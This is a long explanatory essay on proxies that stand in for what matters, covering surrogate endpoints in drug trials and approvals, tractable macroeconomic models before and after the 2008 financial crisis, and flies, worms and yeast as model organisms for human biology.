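- The marker and the outcome go together: *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*).
- Among patients with the same marker reading, the treatment makes no further difference: *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*).

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the last condition "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". Suppose 10 per cent of patients with a high reading die within a year, and 5 per cent of those with a low reading. On placebo 20 per cent of patients have a low reading, and on the drug 80 per cent do. Then 9 per cent die on placebo and 6 per cent on the drug, and the marker accounts for the whole difference. Now suppose the drug also fatally poisons one patient in a hundred. Among patients with low readings, 6 per cent die on the drug and 5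 per cent on placebo, so the condition fails. Yet the drug still reduces deaths overall, from 9 to 7 per cent, and the marker correctly indicated that it would reduce them.

The condition is also hard to verify. Researchers often declare it met when the drug's remaining effect is no longer statistically significant, but a small study can fail to detect a real effect. In a cohort of people with HIV, those on combination therapy developed AIDS at a fifth of the rate of the others. After researchers adjusted for viral load and immune cell counts, the ratio rose to 0.81 and was no longer significant, so the markers seemed to explain nearly all of the therapy's benefit. But the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 3.6, which means that, apart from its effect on the markers, the therapy could have cut the risk by four-fifths or more than tripled it.

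Even a large randomised trial does not randomise patients to their marker readings, so people with a low reading on placebo may be healthier in other ways than people who needed the drug to get there. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022), Prentice's criteria remain important as ideas but have not led to convincing claims that any marker is valid.

### Comparing effects across trials

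Researchers now usually test a marker by collecting many randomised trials and checking whether the drugs that improved the marker most also improved the outcome most. They plot each trial as a point on a graph, with the drug's effect on the marker on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. Here are five invented trials for each of two markers.

| Effect on the marker (points) | Reduction in deaths, marker A | Reduction in deaths, marker B |
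|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 4 | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 13% | 20% |
| 8 | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% |

For marker A, the best straight line through the points is

reduction in deaths = 0.6 + 1.9 × effect on the marker.

The line misses the five results by 0.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and the squares of these misses total 3.6. Ignoring the marker and guessing the average of 12 per cent every time would give squared misses totalling 148. The trial-level R-squared is the share of that total that the line removes, 1 − 3.6 ÷ 148, or about 0.98. If a sixth drug moved marker A by 7 points, we could reasonably expect about 14 per cent fewer deaths.

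The same calculation for marker B gives 0.03. All five drugs improved marker B and reduced deaths, by the same 12 per cent on average, but the size of the change in the marker barely predicts the size of the benefit. Drugs can therefore work even when the R-squared is low. A low R-squared can also result from small, noisy trials, or from drugs that all change the marker by about the same amount.

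Real breast cancer trials show almost as large a gap between how well a marker predicts a patient's outcome and how well it predicts a treatment's benefit. When patients take drugs before surgery, the surgeon sometimes finds no cancer left, which doctors call a complete response. Buyse and colleagues report that in 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a relapse or other bad outcome at less than half the rate of the rest. But the trial-level R-squared was 0.03, so treatments that produced more complete responses did not predictably do more to prevent relapse. Patients with milder disease may do better on both measures whichever drug they take. Doctors may also treat patients more aggressively after surgery if cancer remains, which can hide a benefit of the first drug.

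Disease-free survival (time without a recurrence or death) predicts overall survival much better in women with early HER2-positive breast cancer who take a targeted drug after surgery, with an R-squared of 0.85 across eight trials. It takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen for a fifth to die, so a valid surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

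### HIV, blood pressure and cholesterol

HIV researchers first relied on the CD4 count, a count of one type of immune cell that the virus destroys. The Concorde trial assigned 1,749 people without symptoms to take the drug zidovudine either immediately or only once they fell ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92 per cent of those patients were alive, against 94 per cent of the others. *Surrogate endpoints* cited the first report of this result as a reason to doubt the CD4 count as a marker.

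In the mid-1990s laboratories began to measure viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. In a trial published in 1997, patients took either two older drugs or the same two plus a third, indinavir. The three drugs together suppressed the virus far better, and 6 per cent of the patients taking them developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those taking two. American deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997 as three-drug treatment spread.

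In July 1997 advisers to the FDA backed viral load as a basis for full approval of HIV drugs. The panel's chairman, quoted by Seachrist in BioWorld, called the data "extraordinarily strong" but insisted on follow-up studies. The Treatment Action Group, an activist organization, also supported the change but worried that the agency had scheduled no presentations on earlier surrogates that had failed. The FDA later explained that trials measuring illness and death were no longer necessary or feasible for every new HIV drug, because so few patients on good treatment now fell ill.

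Viral load and CD4 count were successful but imperfect substitutes for AIDS and death in HIV trials. *Human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level and CD4 count* (2000) pooled 16 trials of one older class of drugs, with 13,045 patients. Drugs that lowered viral load more tended to prevent more AIDS and death. But when the analysts considered both markers together, only the change in CD4 count remained significant, and two treatment comparisons with similar changes in the markers could have different outcomes.

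The evidence for blood pressure is older and larger. In 1967 American doctors reported a trial in 143 men with very high blood pressure. Severe complications struck 27 of the 70 men on placebo and 2 of the 73 on treatment. A 2021 pooled analysis of 48 trials, with about 345,000 participants, found that each 5-point fall in systolic pressure (the upper figure of a reading) cut major cardiovascular events by about 10 per cent.

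LDL cholesterol was a riskier substitute, because when the FDA approved the first statin, lovastatin, in 1987 for lowering cholesterol, nobody had shown that statins saved lives. An older drug, clofibrate, had also lowered cholesterol, but in a large trial more men died on it than on placebo. In a 1994 Scandinavian trial of 4,444 heart patients, 8 per cent of those on simvastatin died, compared with 12 per cent of those on placebo. By 2010 researchers had pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 people and found that each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL went with about 22 per cent fewer major vascular events and 10 per cent fewer deaths.

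### Why a marker can work for one drug and fail for another

The statin trials validated LDL as a substitute for cardiovascular events only for statins, not for other drugs such as torcetrapib and evacetrapib. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 31 per cent without preventing cardiovascular events. Yet ezetimibe, which reduces the absorption of cholesterol from the gut, produced roughly the benefit expected from the statin trials.

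The effects that bypass the marker are about the same across trials of similar drugs, so a line fitted to past results predicts new ones well. But past trials don't show what those effects will be for a drug that works differently. For example, antiretroviral drugs raise CD4 counts by stopping the virus, and patients benefit. Interleukin-2, which makes immune cells multiply, also raised CD4 counts, by about 160 cells per cubic millimetre in a trial with some 4,100 patients, but it did not reduce serious illness or death.

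Blood pressure is a more reliable substitute because drugs of several classes lower both pressure and cardiovascular risk, but it has exceptions too. In a large American trial, patients on doxazosin had about twice the heart failure risk of patients on a diuretic, although their systolic pressure was only 2 or 3 mmHg higher.

A marker can also stop being a valid substitute because treatment changes. Buyse and colleagues give the example of advanced bowel cancer, where the marker was progression-free survival, the time until a tumour grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. When patients had few options after their first drug stopped working, its R-squared with overall survival was 0.98, from 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, from a period with better second treatments, it was 0.46. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* accordingly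 warns companies not to assume that a marker accepted for one drug will be acceptable for another.

### How often surrogates hold up

Cancer researchers have done the most to count how often surrogates are valid. Prasad and colleagues (2015), in *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology*, found 36 articles that reported 65 trial-level correlations between a surrogate and overall survival. They rated 34 of the correlations as low (*r* of 0.7 or less), 16 as medium and 15, or 23 per cent, as high (*r* of 0.85 or more). These surrogates are not a random sample, because researchers tested only those they thought worth testing. The data are also incomplete. Only five of the articles looked for unpublished trials, and those five could use only 352 of the 684 eligible trials.

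Most surrogates in use had not reached even that stage. Kemp and Prasad (2017) report in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* that the FDA approved cancer drugs for 55 uses based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014, and that nobody had published a trial-level study for 36 of those uses. They also concede that the cut-offs for "low" and "high" are arbitrary.

Outside cancer, *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (Wallach et al., 2024) examined 37 markers from the FDA's table. It found no pooled analysis of trials for 22 of them, which is not evidence for or against those markers. The other 15 yielded 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome, and 59 of these had a reported correlation or R-squared. Of those 59, 10 (17 per cent) had at least one strong result.

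Another way to check surrogates is to see whether they exaggerate the benefits of treatment. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes*, matched 84 trials that used surrogates with 101 that measured outcomes patients care about, all from six leading journals in 2005 and 2006. In the 134 trials with yes-or-no results, the estimated benefit was 47 per cent larger when the endpoint was a surrogate. Surrogate trials were also more likely to report success (62 per cent did, compared with 37 per cent of the others).

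But these trials tested different treatments, so the gap doesn't measure how much smaller any one drug's benefit is on the outcome than on the marker. Some of the gap may reflect whether a trial took place at a single centre. When Ciani and colleagues also adjusted for this, the gap fell to 28 per cent and could have been due to chance. They describe complete failures of a surrogate as "relatively rare".

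### Approving drugs before the proof

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions that lack good alternative treatments. The company needs to show only an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and must then run a confirmatory trial. Regulators argue that patients who will die within a year or two can't wait five years for certainty. HIV drugs reached patients this way, and so did imatinib, which turned a usually fatal leukaemia into a manageable disease.

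In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 179,000 older Americans received cancer drugs between accelerated approval and the final decision (or the end of 2020), and gained about 76,000 years of life in total. That averages five months each, but three approvals produced 68 per cent of the gain, and only 45 per cent of patients received a drug with a proven survival benefit. The total may be somewhat too high, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit.

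Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases and did not in 19, while 7 had no results yet. So about half of the cancer drugs approved on a surrogate had a confirmed benefit once results arrived. Longer or larger trials might still find a benefit for some of the 19, but even a statistically significant improvement may be too small for patients to notice (AACR, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit*, 2024).

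Critics object mainly to what happens after approval. Of the 48 cancer approvals that the FDA converted to regular status between 2013 and 2023, 29 rested on surrogates again, so the follow-up evidence that was supposed to check the surrogate often relied on one too. Surrogates also may not save much time. Kemp and Prasad compare two breast cancer drugs, one tested for survival in patients with later-stage disease and the other tested on a surrogate in newly treated patients. Both trials took about three and a half years, but the second opened up a larger market. Kemp and Prasad would allow surrogates in dire conditions only once a trial of survival or quality of life has finished recruiting. In December 2022 Congress moved partway toward this by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and by making it easier to withdraw a drug that fails.

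### Elevidys

The gene therapy Elevidys met the critics' condition, but the dispute continued. Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens. The full gene is too long for the virus that carries it, so the company Sarepta delivers a shortened version, which makes a protein called microdystrophin. People born with certain shortened forms of dystrophin have milder disease, which gave some reason for hope. But microdystrophin is artificial, and finding it in muscle mainly shows that the gene has arrived and is producing the protein.

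In June 2023 the FDA granted the treatment accelerated approval for boys of four and five who could still walk. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible, overruled reviewers who doubted that the protein predicted a benefit. The confirmatory trial had already enrolled its 125 boys, and its results came out four months later. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points in a year and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The treated boys did somewhat better on timed tests, such as getting up from the floor. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again, and the FDA gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

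In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's therapy. That November the FDA removed patients who can't walk from the approved use and added its most serious warning. Sarepta points to longer follow-up, in which treated boys' advantage over untreated boys from other studies has grown, though without randomisation the two groups may differ in other ways. Pfizer's rival therapy also produced a shortened dystrophin, and in 2024 it failed to improve movement in a placebo-controlled trial.

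Elevidys was still on sale in July 2026, when *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported declining sales and new competition. The marker is still disputed. In September, the column *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne* (W. J. Lee, 2026) argued that the agency should require evidence that microdystrophin predicts a clinical benefit. The FDA had first approved a drug on that assumption more than three years earlier.

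## Tractable macroeconomic models and the 2008 financial crisis

Macroeconomists can't run controlled experiments on whole economies, so they depend more heavily on models than medical researchers do. Before 2008, most academic work on booms and recessions used versions of one simplified model, which economists chose partly because it was tractable, meaning that they could solve it. The usual version had no banks. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the United States was soon in its worst recession since the 1930s. Critics said economists had missed the danger because they had left out whatever made the mathematics too hard.

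### How the standard model worked

Economists call these models dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. They follow an economy over time, hit it with random shocks and solve for all its markets at once. The simplest one in wide use before the crisis was the New Keynesian model, which Blanchard (2008), in *The State of Macro*, boils down to three relations. A common way to write them is

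output gap = expected future output gap − *a* × (interest rate − expected inflation) + demand shock

inflation = *b* × expected future inflation + *k* × output gap

interest rate = *c* × inflation + *d* × output gap.

The output gap is the difference between output and the level it would reach if all prices adjusted immediately. The other quantities are also differences from their normal levels, in percentage points.

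The first equation describes a household that plans ahead and spends more today when saving earns less. The second describes firms that change their prices slowly. In the usual version, each firm has a fixed chance each quarter of being able to change its price, so it has to consider future costs when it does. The third is the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. Shocks come from outside the model, which doesn't explain them.

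Suppose that *a* is 1, *k* is 0.1, *c* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.5, and that households suddenly want to spend 3.3 per cent less for one quarter. Everyone expects normal conditions afterwards, so the expected terms are zero. The central bank's rule gives an interest rate of 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65 times the output gap. The first equation becomes

output gap = −0.65 × output gap − 3.3,

which gives an output gap of −2. Output falls by 2 per cent, inflation by 0.2 points and the interest rate by 1.3 points. Without the rate cut, output would have fallen by the full 3.3 per cent. In the next quarter the economy is back to normal.

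Central banks used larger versions, in which recoveries take longer because households have spending habits, wages are slow to change and changing investment plans quickly is costly for firms. The best-known version, which Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published in 2007, has 36 estimated parameters but also always returns to its steady state.

Two simplifications kept these models solvable. The first was to let a single household represent everyone. With no other households to borrow from, it can't default on a debt to one, and it has little use for a bank. The second was to assume that the economy stays close to its steady state, where straight lines approximate curves well. In the example above, a shock twice as large has exactly twice the effect. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2018) defend this second choice in *On DSGE Models*. They argue that the approximations were very accurate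 for shocks of the size seen in the United States since the Second World War, that they let economists use many existing statistical tools, and that computers couldn't yet solve and estimate large models without them.

Bank runs are nonlinear, as an example in the same article illustrates. Shadow banks, which lend like banks but have no deposit insurance, hold assets worth 120 and owe 100 in short-term debt. If they all had to sell at once, prices would drop, but the assets would still fetch more than 100. Creditors would be repaid even in a panic, so they have no reason to start one. Then house prices slip and the assets are worth 110. The shadow banks are still solvent, but a fire sale would now raise only 95. A creditor who expects the others to pull out should pull out too, so fear alone can bring down the system. An earlier fall of the same size, from 130 to 120, would not have made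 a run possible.

### The confidence of 2003 and 2008

In January 2003 the Nobel laureate Robert Lucas told the American Economic Association that the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes". The address, which Lucas published as *Macroeconomic Priorities*, also estimated how much people would gain if policy removed every remaining swing in consumption. His formula was

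gain = ½ × risk aversion × (standard deviation of consumption around its trend)².

Between 1947 and 2001 the standard deviation was 0.032. With a risk aversion of 1, the gain is ½ × 0.032², or about 0.0005. Someone who spends $40,000 a year would pay about $20 a year to eliminate business cycles. With a risk aversion of 4, the top of the range Lucas mentioned, they would pay about $80.

Lucas thought depressions were possible. He partly credited existing policies for the calm and argued that better ones could add little. But there was no depression between 1947 and 2001, so he could not estimate from his data how likely one was or what avoiding one would be worth.

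Blanchard's paper came out in August 2008, a month before Lehman failed. He wrote in the abstract, "The state of macro is good." Krugman quoted the line against him in *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009). The rest of the paper is much less positive. Blanchard called the first two equations of the basic model "patently false". He complained that economists added assumptions to make models fit and carried those assumptions from one model to the next with little discussion. He also wrote that the turmoil already under way showed that "financial institutions matter" but had not yet made output more volatile.

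### The case against the models

Krugman argued that economists "mistook beauty, clad in impressive-looking mathematics, for truth". Colander, Föllmer and colleagues argued in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009) that researchers kept the mathematics manageable by assuming a representative household with rational expectations (forecasts that agree with the economist's own model), which left out the differences between people that drive financial markets. Work on crises by earlier economists such as Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger fell out of favour. When the crisis came, economists had to set aside their standard models and improvise.

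In *Macroeconomics after the Crisis*, Caballero (2010) objected that economists at the core of the field had become fascinated by its internal logic. They were "fine-tuning" around a local maximum when they should have been exploring widely. He was not much bothered that economists had failed to predict the crisis. The economists he criticized resemble the gem hunters who settled for a ruby, since a decent model with good tools discourages people from looking for a better one. In an interview that the economist Timothy Taylor posted on his blog, Conversable Economist (2011), Caballero also described something very like surrogation. He said useful shortcuts had become part of an artificial "reality" that economists then confused with the real one.

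Paul Romer's *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016) argued that modellers attributed recessions to imaginary shocks that nobody had observed. Romer compared one of these shocks to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. With enough such shocks, a model can fit almost any history. Del Negro and Schorfheide's *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* (2012) unintentionally provides an example. The interest-rate rule in their model implied rates below zero in the recession, and the linear version had no floor at zero. That version could match the slightly positive actual rates only with a series of "contractionary monetary policy shocks", which were partly a result of the missing floor.

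Tractability alone can't explain the gap. In 1983, Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig had published a model of bank runs simple enough for any graduate student to work through. Fitting runs into a model of the whole economy was the hard part. Blanchard complained in 2008 that macroeconomic articles had come to follow rules as strict as a haiku's, starting with a complete economy and then adding one small twist. He wanted economists to study single mechanisms separately before putting them into the full model. If he was right, the mistake was insisting on the full model from the start, which made a problem that economists could already solve look intractable.

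### The case for the defence

Christiano and colleagues concede that their models gave no sign that the economy was becoming vulnerable. They add that almost all regulators, bankers and other economists also failed to notice how large and fragile shadow banking had become.

Defenders of these models reject the charge that modellers had ignored finance. In 1999 Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist published a model with a "financial accelerator". If a firm has assets of 100 and debts of 80, and its assets lose 5 per cent of their value, its own stake falls from 20 to 15, a loss of a quarter. Lenders consider it a worse risk and charge it more interest, so it invests less. When many firms do this, asset prices fall further and the firms' stakes shrink again.

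When economists tested the financial accelerator on pre-crisis data, it made only a modest difference. Christiano and colleagues cite a comparison in which adding either of two kinds of credit friction did not substantially improve the standard model. The stock market crash of 1987 and the end of the technology boom in 2001 had also done little harm to output. An economist who chose a model in 2006 by how well it fitted the American data would have had little reason to include finance.

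This answers the charge of carelessness well, but it depends on which data economists looked at. Data from years without a crisis can't show how much a mechanism matters during one. Sweden, Finland and Norway had severe banking crises in the early 1990s, as did Japan later in the decade and much of East Asia in 1997. The accelerator also concerned the finances of borrowing firms, while the 2008 crisis began with lenders.

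The other main defence is that no model could have forecast the crisis. Caballero calls severe crises "essentially unpredictable", because they would do much less damage if people saw them coming. If everyone knew that banks would fail in October, they would withdraw their money in September. But this argument applies mostly to the date of a crisis, just as an engineer may be able to see that a bridge is overloaded without being able to say when it will fall.

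### Would a model with finance have forecast the slump?

Del Negro and Schorfheide tested this by giving models only the data available at each of three past dates and comparing their forecasts with the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. One model was the Smets–Wouters model with data on long-run inflation expectations. Another added to this the financial accelerator and data on the spread between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and ten-year government bonds. This spread widens when lenders are afraid.

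In October 2007 the models predicted lower growth than professional forecasters, who expected at least 0.5 per cent a quarter. But every model put the chance of a fall in output as deep as the one at the end of 2008 below 5 per cent. In July 2008 the models that included finance predicted roughly zero growth for the last quarter of the year, with a wide margin of error that almost included the actual result. Unlike the professional forecasters, these models did not predict a strong rebound in 2009, and none occurred.

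The most quoted result comes from January 2009.

| Forecast made on 10 January 2009 | Growth in the last quarter of 2008 |
|---|---|
| Standard model, data to September | +0.5% |
| Model with finance, data to September | 0% |
| Model with finance, plus spreads and interest rates for October to December | about −1.3% |
| Professional forecasters | about −1.3% |
| Actual | about −1.7% |

By then the quarter was over, and Lehman had gone bankrupt almost four months earlier. The third model used bond prices that already reflected the panic to estimate a fall that had already happened. Adding finance moved the estimate by half a point, and adding the latest data moved it by another 1.3 points. In a blog post on the test, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide call the result "a small achievement" and conclude that such models can forecast decently with the right information.

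The models that included finance were better at predicting what came next. *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide, 2014) used a model built from ingredients published before the crisis. Once the data included the jump in financial stress, the model predicted a sharp contraction with a mild fall in inflation, a combination many critics had thought such models could not produce. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), reports that removing the financial part makes forecasts of the slow recovery much worse. Without it, the recession in the model comes from a series of temporary shocks, and the model keeps predicting a quick return to normal.

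The weakness of these tests is that the economists chose which old components to combine, and which spread to use as an input, after they knew the crisis had been financial. In 2007 the accelerator was one of many available extensions. Bernanke, who had helped invent it, was then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and that May he said he did not expect significant spillovers from risky mortgages to the rest of the economy.

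### Who gave warning

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming, according to Bruegel's *How economists got it so wrong?* (2009). Some people had. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that investment managers had an incentive to take hidden risks that paid slightly more in most years but lost heavily in a few, like selling earthquake insurance without keeping reserves. If banks then did not know which of them had made the losses, they might stop lending to one another and cause a full-blown crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided".

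Rajan described how a crisis could happen but did not predict one. He reasoned from pay and incentives, and from some data on banks, without using a model of the whole economy.

In *"No One Saw This Coming"* (2009), Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, looked for people who had publicly predicted a property crash that would lead to a recession, explained their reasoning and given some idea of the timing. He found twelve, including Wynne Godley, Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Steve Keen. Many of them tracked debt and the flow of credit, which the standard model left out. This supports the critics, since it suggests that people who looked for evidence of the danger could find it.

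But Bezemer chose people who had been right, so his list can't show how often the same methods gave false alarms. Some of the twelve also made bad predictions. Keen expected Australian house prices to fall by about 40 per cent, but they soon reached new highs. Peter Schiff, an investor on the list, later warned repeatedly of a dollar collapse that did not happen. Hindsight bias also makes the successful warnings look clearer now than they did then.

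A fairer test applies one rule to every country and year, as *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood et al., 2022) did with postwar data from many countries. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis in the next three was about 40 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in normal times. About three in five of these warnings would have been false alarms over that period, but a regulator could still have used them. A 40 per cent chance of a banking crisis is a good reason to make banks hold more capital, though it is much too low to justify announcing a crash.

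### What economists changed

Economists added finance to the standard model soon after the crisis, which was possible because they already had a model to build on. Del Negro and colleagues replaced the equation in the Smets–Wouters model that links the return on capital to the safe interest rate, and added an equation for borrowers' wealth. Setting one parameter and the financial shocks to zero gives the original model again. The original model's slow-moving prices also turned out to be necessary. According to Christiano and colleagues, a model with financial trouble but flexible prices would wrongly predict a boom in industries that don't rely much on borrowing.

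Other changes contradicted the older models. A well-known 2010 study attributed about half of the fluctuations in American output to changes in how efficiently the economy produces new capital. When a 2014 study by Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno added financial data such as share prices, that figure fell to 13 per cent, and changes in how risky individual firms were explained 60 per cent. The earlier explanation implied that share prices should rise in recessions, but nobody noticed this while the data left them out.

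Economists have also begun to replace the single household in their models with many, some of which can't borrow. In the old model, a cut in interest rates works mainly by leading the household to spend sooner. In a 2018 model by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante, few households respond that way, and most of the effect comes later, as their extra spending raises other people's incomes. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the new models of bank runs were still in their infancy, partly because they assume people know the odds of a crisis, which is hard to believe of an event that happens two or three times a century.

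Caballero had predicted that bringing such work into the DSGE framework would be futile. The forecasts of the slow recovery are evidence against this, though they don't show that some other starting point would have been worse. Blanchard has been more hopeful. According to Bruegel's *The state of macro redux* (2016), he wrote that year that DSGE models should provide the structure into which economists fit findings from other fields, but did not yet do so. In *Convergence?* (2025), he reviewed forty years of mainstream macroeconomics and argued, much as he had in August 2008, that the field had largely converged, mostly for the better.

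## Flies, worms and mice as stand-ins for human biology

Biologists chose many of their laboratory species partly because the animals are small, cheap and quick to breed, much as macroeconomists chose their standard model partly because they could solve it. Biologists have learned a great deal about how human cells work from these species, but results in them have been poor predictors of whether a drug will help patients.

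### What makes a species a model organism

*What's so special about model organisms?* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2011) defines model organisms as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially more complex ones. The US National Institutes of Health recognises thirteen, including the mouse, the zebrafish, the fruit fly, a nematode worm and the weed thale cress. The term was still rare in the late 1980s. Alignment researchers have since borrowed it for AI models they deliberately train to misbehave.

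Many laboratory animals don't qualify as model organisms. The biologist Scott Gilbert studies how turtles grow their shells because turtles turn soft tissue into bone, but he called them a "horrible system" for anyone who wants research material on a given day. He chose the animal to suit his question, and his results may apply only to turtles. Researchers who work on the nematode worm want to understand the whole animal, from its genes to its behaviour, and expect much of what they find to apply far beyond worms. They also share standard strains, stock centres and databases, which make further experiments easier. Those advantages can make it hard for a field to move to other species. Ankeny and Leonelli report that competition for grants pushes biologists towards the favoured species, which may help to explain why they neglect many human genes.

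Biologists chose model organisms for convenience before they had good evidence that the results would generalise. According to Ankeny and Leonelli, they were developing several of the main model organisms before they understood how far different species share the same genes. The fly and the worm even looked like poor choices in some ways, since both are highly specialised and many of their genes have diverged far from the mammalian versions.

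### Three bets on convenient animals

Thomas Hunt Morgan began breeding fruit flies at Columbia University in about 1908. The flies can be kept in milk bottles and produce a new generation in under two weeks. In 1910 he found a male with white eyes instead of red. When he mated it with red-eyed females, almost all the offspring had red eyes. Some of the grandsons had white eyes, but none of the granddaughters did. Morgan concluded that the gene was on the X chromosome. A male has only one X, so he has no second copy to make up for a faulty one. Haemophilia passes from a man through his daughters to some of his grandsons for the same reason. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant then worked out the order of genes along a chromosome from how often parents passed on two traits together. In 1983 geneticists used the same principle to find the rough location of the gene for Huntington's disease.

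In October 1963, the laboratory of Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, asked the Medical Research Council to fund work on how cells develop. The proposal, which Hobert Lab's *Worm History* reproduces, pointed out that biologists had worked out the basic processes of genetics in bacteria and viruses, and that "their applicability to the higher forms of life could be tested afterwards". Brenner wanted to study development in the same way, starting with a simple organism. He needed an animal that had few cells and a short life cycle, and that he could grow in large numbers and breed for genetic experiments. It had to have several types of cell but did not otherwise have to resemble a human. He proposed the worm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*, which has about a thousand cells and matures in three and a half days, and later switched to its relative *C. elegans*.

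The proposal's first task was to identify every cell in the worm and trace its ancestry, which John Sulston and colleagues completed in 1983. They found that a worm produces 1,090 body cells, of which 131 always die at predictable times. Robert Horvitz and his colleagues identified genes that control these deaths. One protects cells and resembles BCL2, a human gene that cancer researchers had already found in lymphomas. Human BCL2 also prevents cell deaths when researchers put it into worms. In 2016 the FDA approved venetoclax, a leukaemia drug that blocks the BCL2 protein and so allows cancer cells to die. Biologists had first chosen the worm for a different reason, to study the nervous system (Ankeny 2001).

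In Heidelberg in the late 1970s, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus looked for the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments. They fed flies a chemical that damages DNA, bred thousands of lines until some embryos carried two copies of the same mutation, and examined the dead embryos under a microscope. Their 1980 paper described 15 genes. Mutations in some removed a block of neighbouring segments, mutations in others removed every second segment, and mutations in the rest disturbed the pattern within each segment.

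One of the genes, *hedgehog*, named after the mutant's spiky appearance, turned out to have vertebrate versions. In people, faults in one version can stop the front of the brain from dividing into two halves. Faults in *patched*, another of the 15 genes, can leave hedgehog signalling switched on and cause basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. In 2012 the FDA approved vismodegib, which blocks the signal, for advanced cases.

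### Why the bets paid off

Flies, worms and people inherited these genes from a common ancestor that lived more than 500 million years ago. If an animal depends on a gene for many things, most changes to the gene do harm, and natural selection removes them. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* explains that this gives biologists a reason to expect a result to carry over to people before anyone has checked. Macroeconomists have no such reason to expect an economy to behave like a model with one household.

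The most direct test of whether an animal or microbe can stand in for humans is to replace one of its genes with the human version. *From beer to breadboards*, a review of yeast research, describes an early case from 1985. Yeast spores could not germinate after researchers removed their RAS genes, but they could when given a gene that was part yeast and part mammal. Mutated RAS genes are among the most common causes of human cancer.

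In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether human genes could replace their counterparts in yeast, using 414 genes that yeast can't live without. For each one, they supplied the human gene, removed or shut down the yeast gene, and checked whether the yeast grew. The human gene worked in 47 per cent of cases, even though the ancestors of yeast and people separated about a billion years ago.

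How similar the human and yeast genes' sequences were only partly predicted which replacements would work. The process a gene belonged to mattered more. Most human genes for making sterols (cholesterol and its relatives) worked in yeast, while those that start the copying of DNA did not. This is probably because proteins that fit together also evolve together, so a single human protein may not fit the yeast proteins it has to work with. For this reason *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, a later review from the same group, warns that a failed replacement doesn't prove that the two genes do different jobs.

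### What anyone could have known about microRNA in 1993

Worms with a faulty *lin-4* gene repeat the early stages of larval life and never develop properly into adults. In December 1993 Victor Ambros's group reported that the gene produces an RNA molecule only 22 letters long, rather than a protein. In the same issue of *Cell*, Gary Ruvkun's group helped to show that this molecule pairs with matching stretches of the RNA that carries the instructions of another gene, *lin-14*, and so reduces the amount of protein the cell makes from them. Without *lin-4*, the worm keeps making the *lin-14* protein, which causes it to repeat the early larval stages.

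For almost seven years this looked peculiar to worms. In 2000 Ruvkun's group found a second tiny RNA, *let-7*, and reported in November that people, flies and many other animals have it too. By the end of 2001 three groups had found dozens more of these molecules, now called microRNAs. People have hundreds, which probably help control more than half of human protein-coding genes. Ambros and Ruvkun won the Nobel Prize in 2024.

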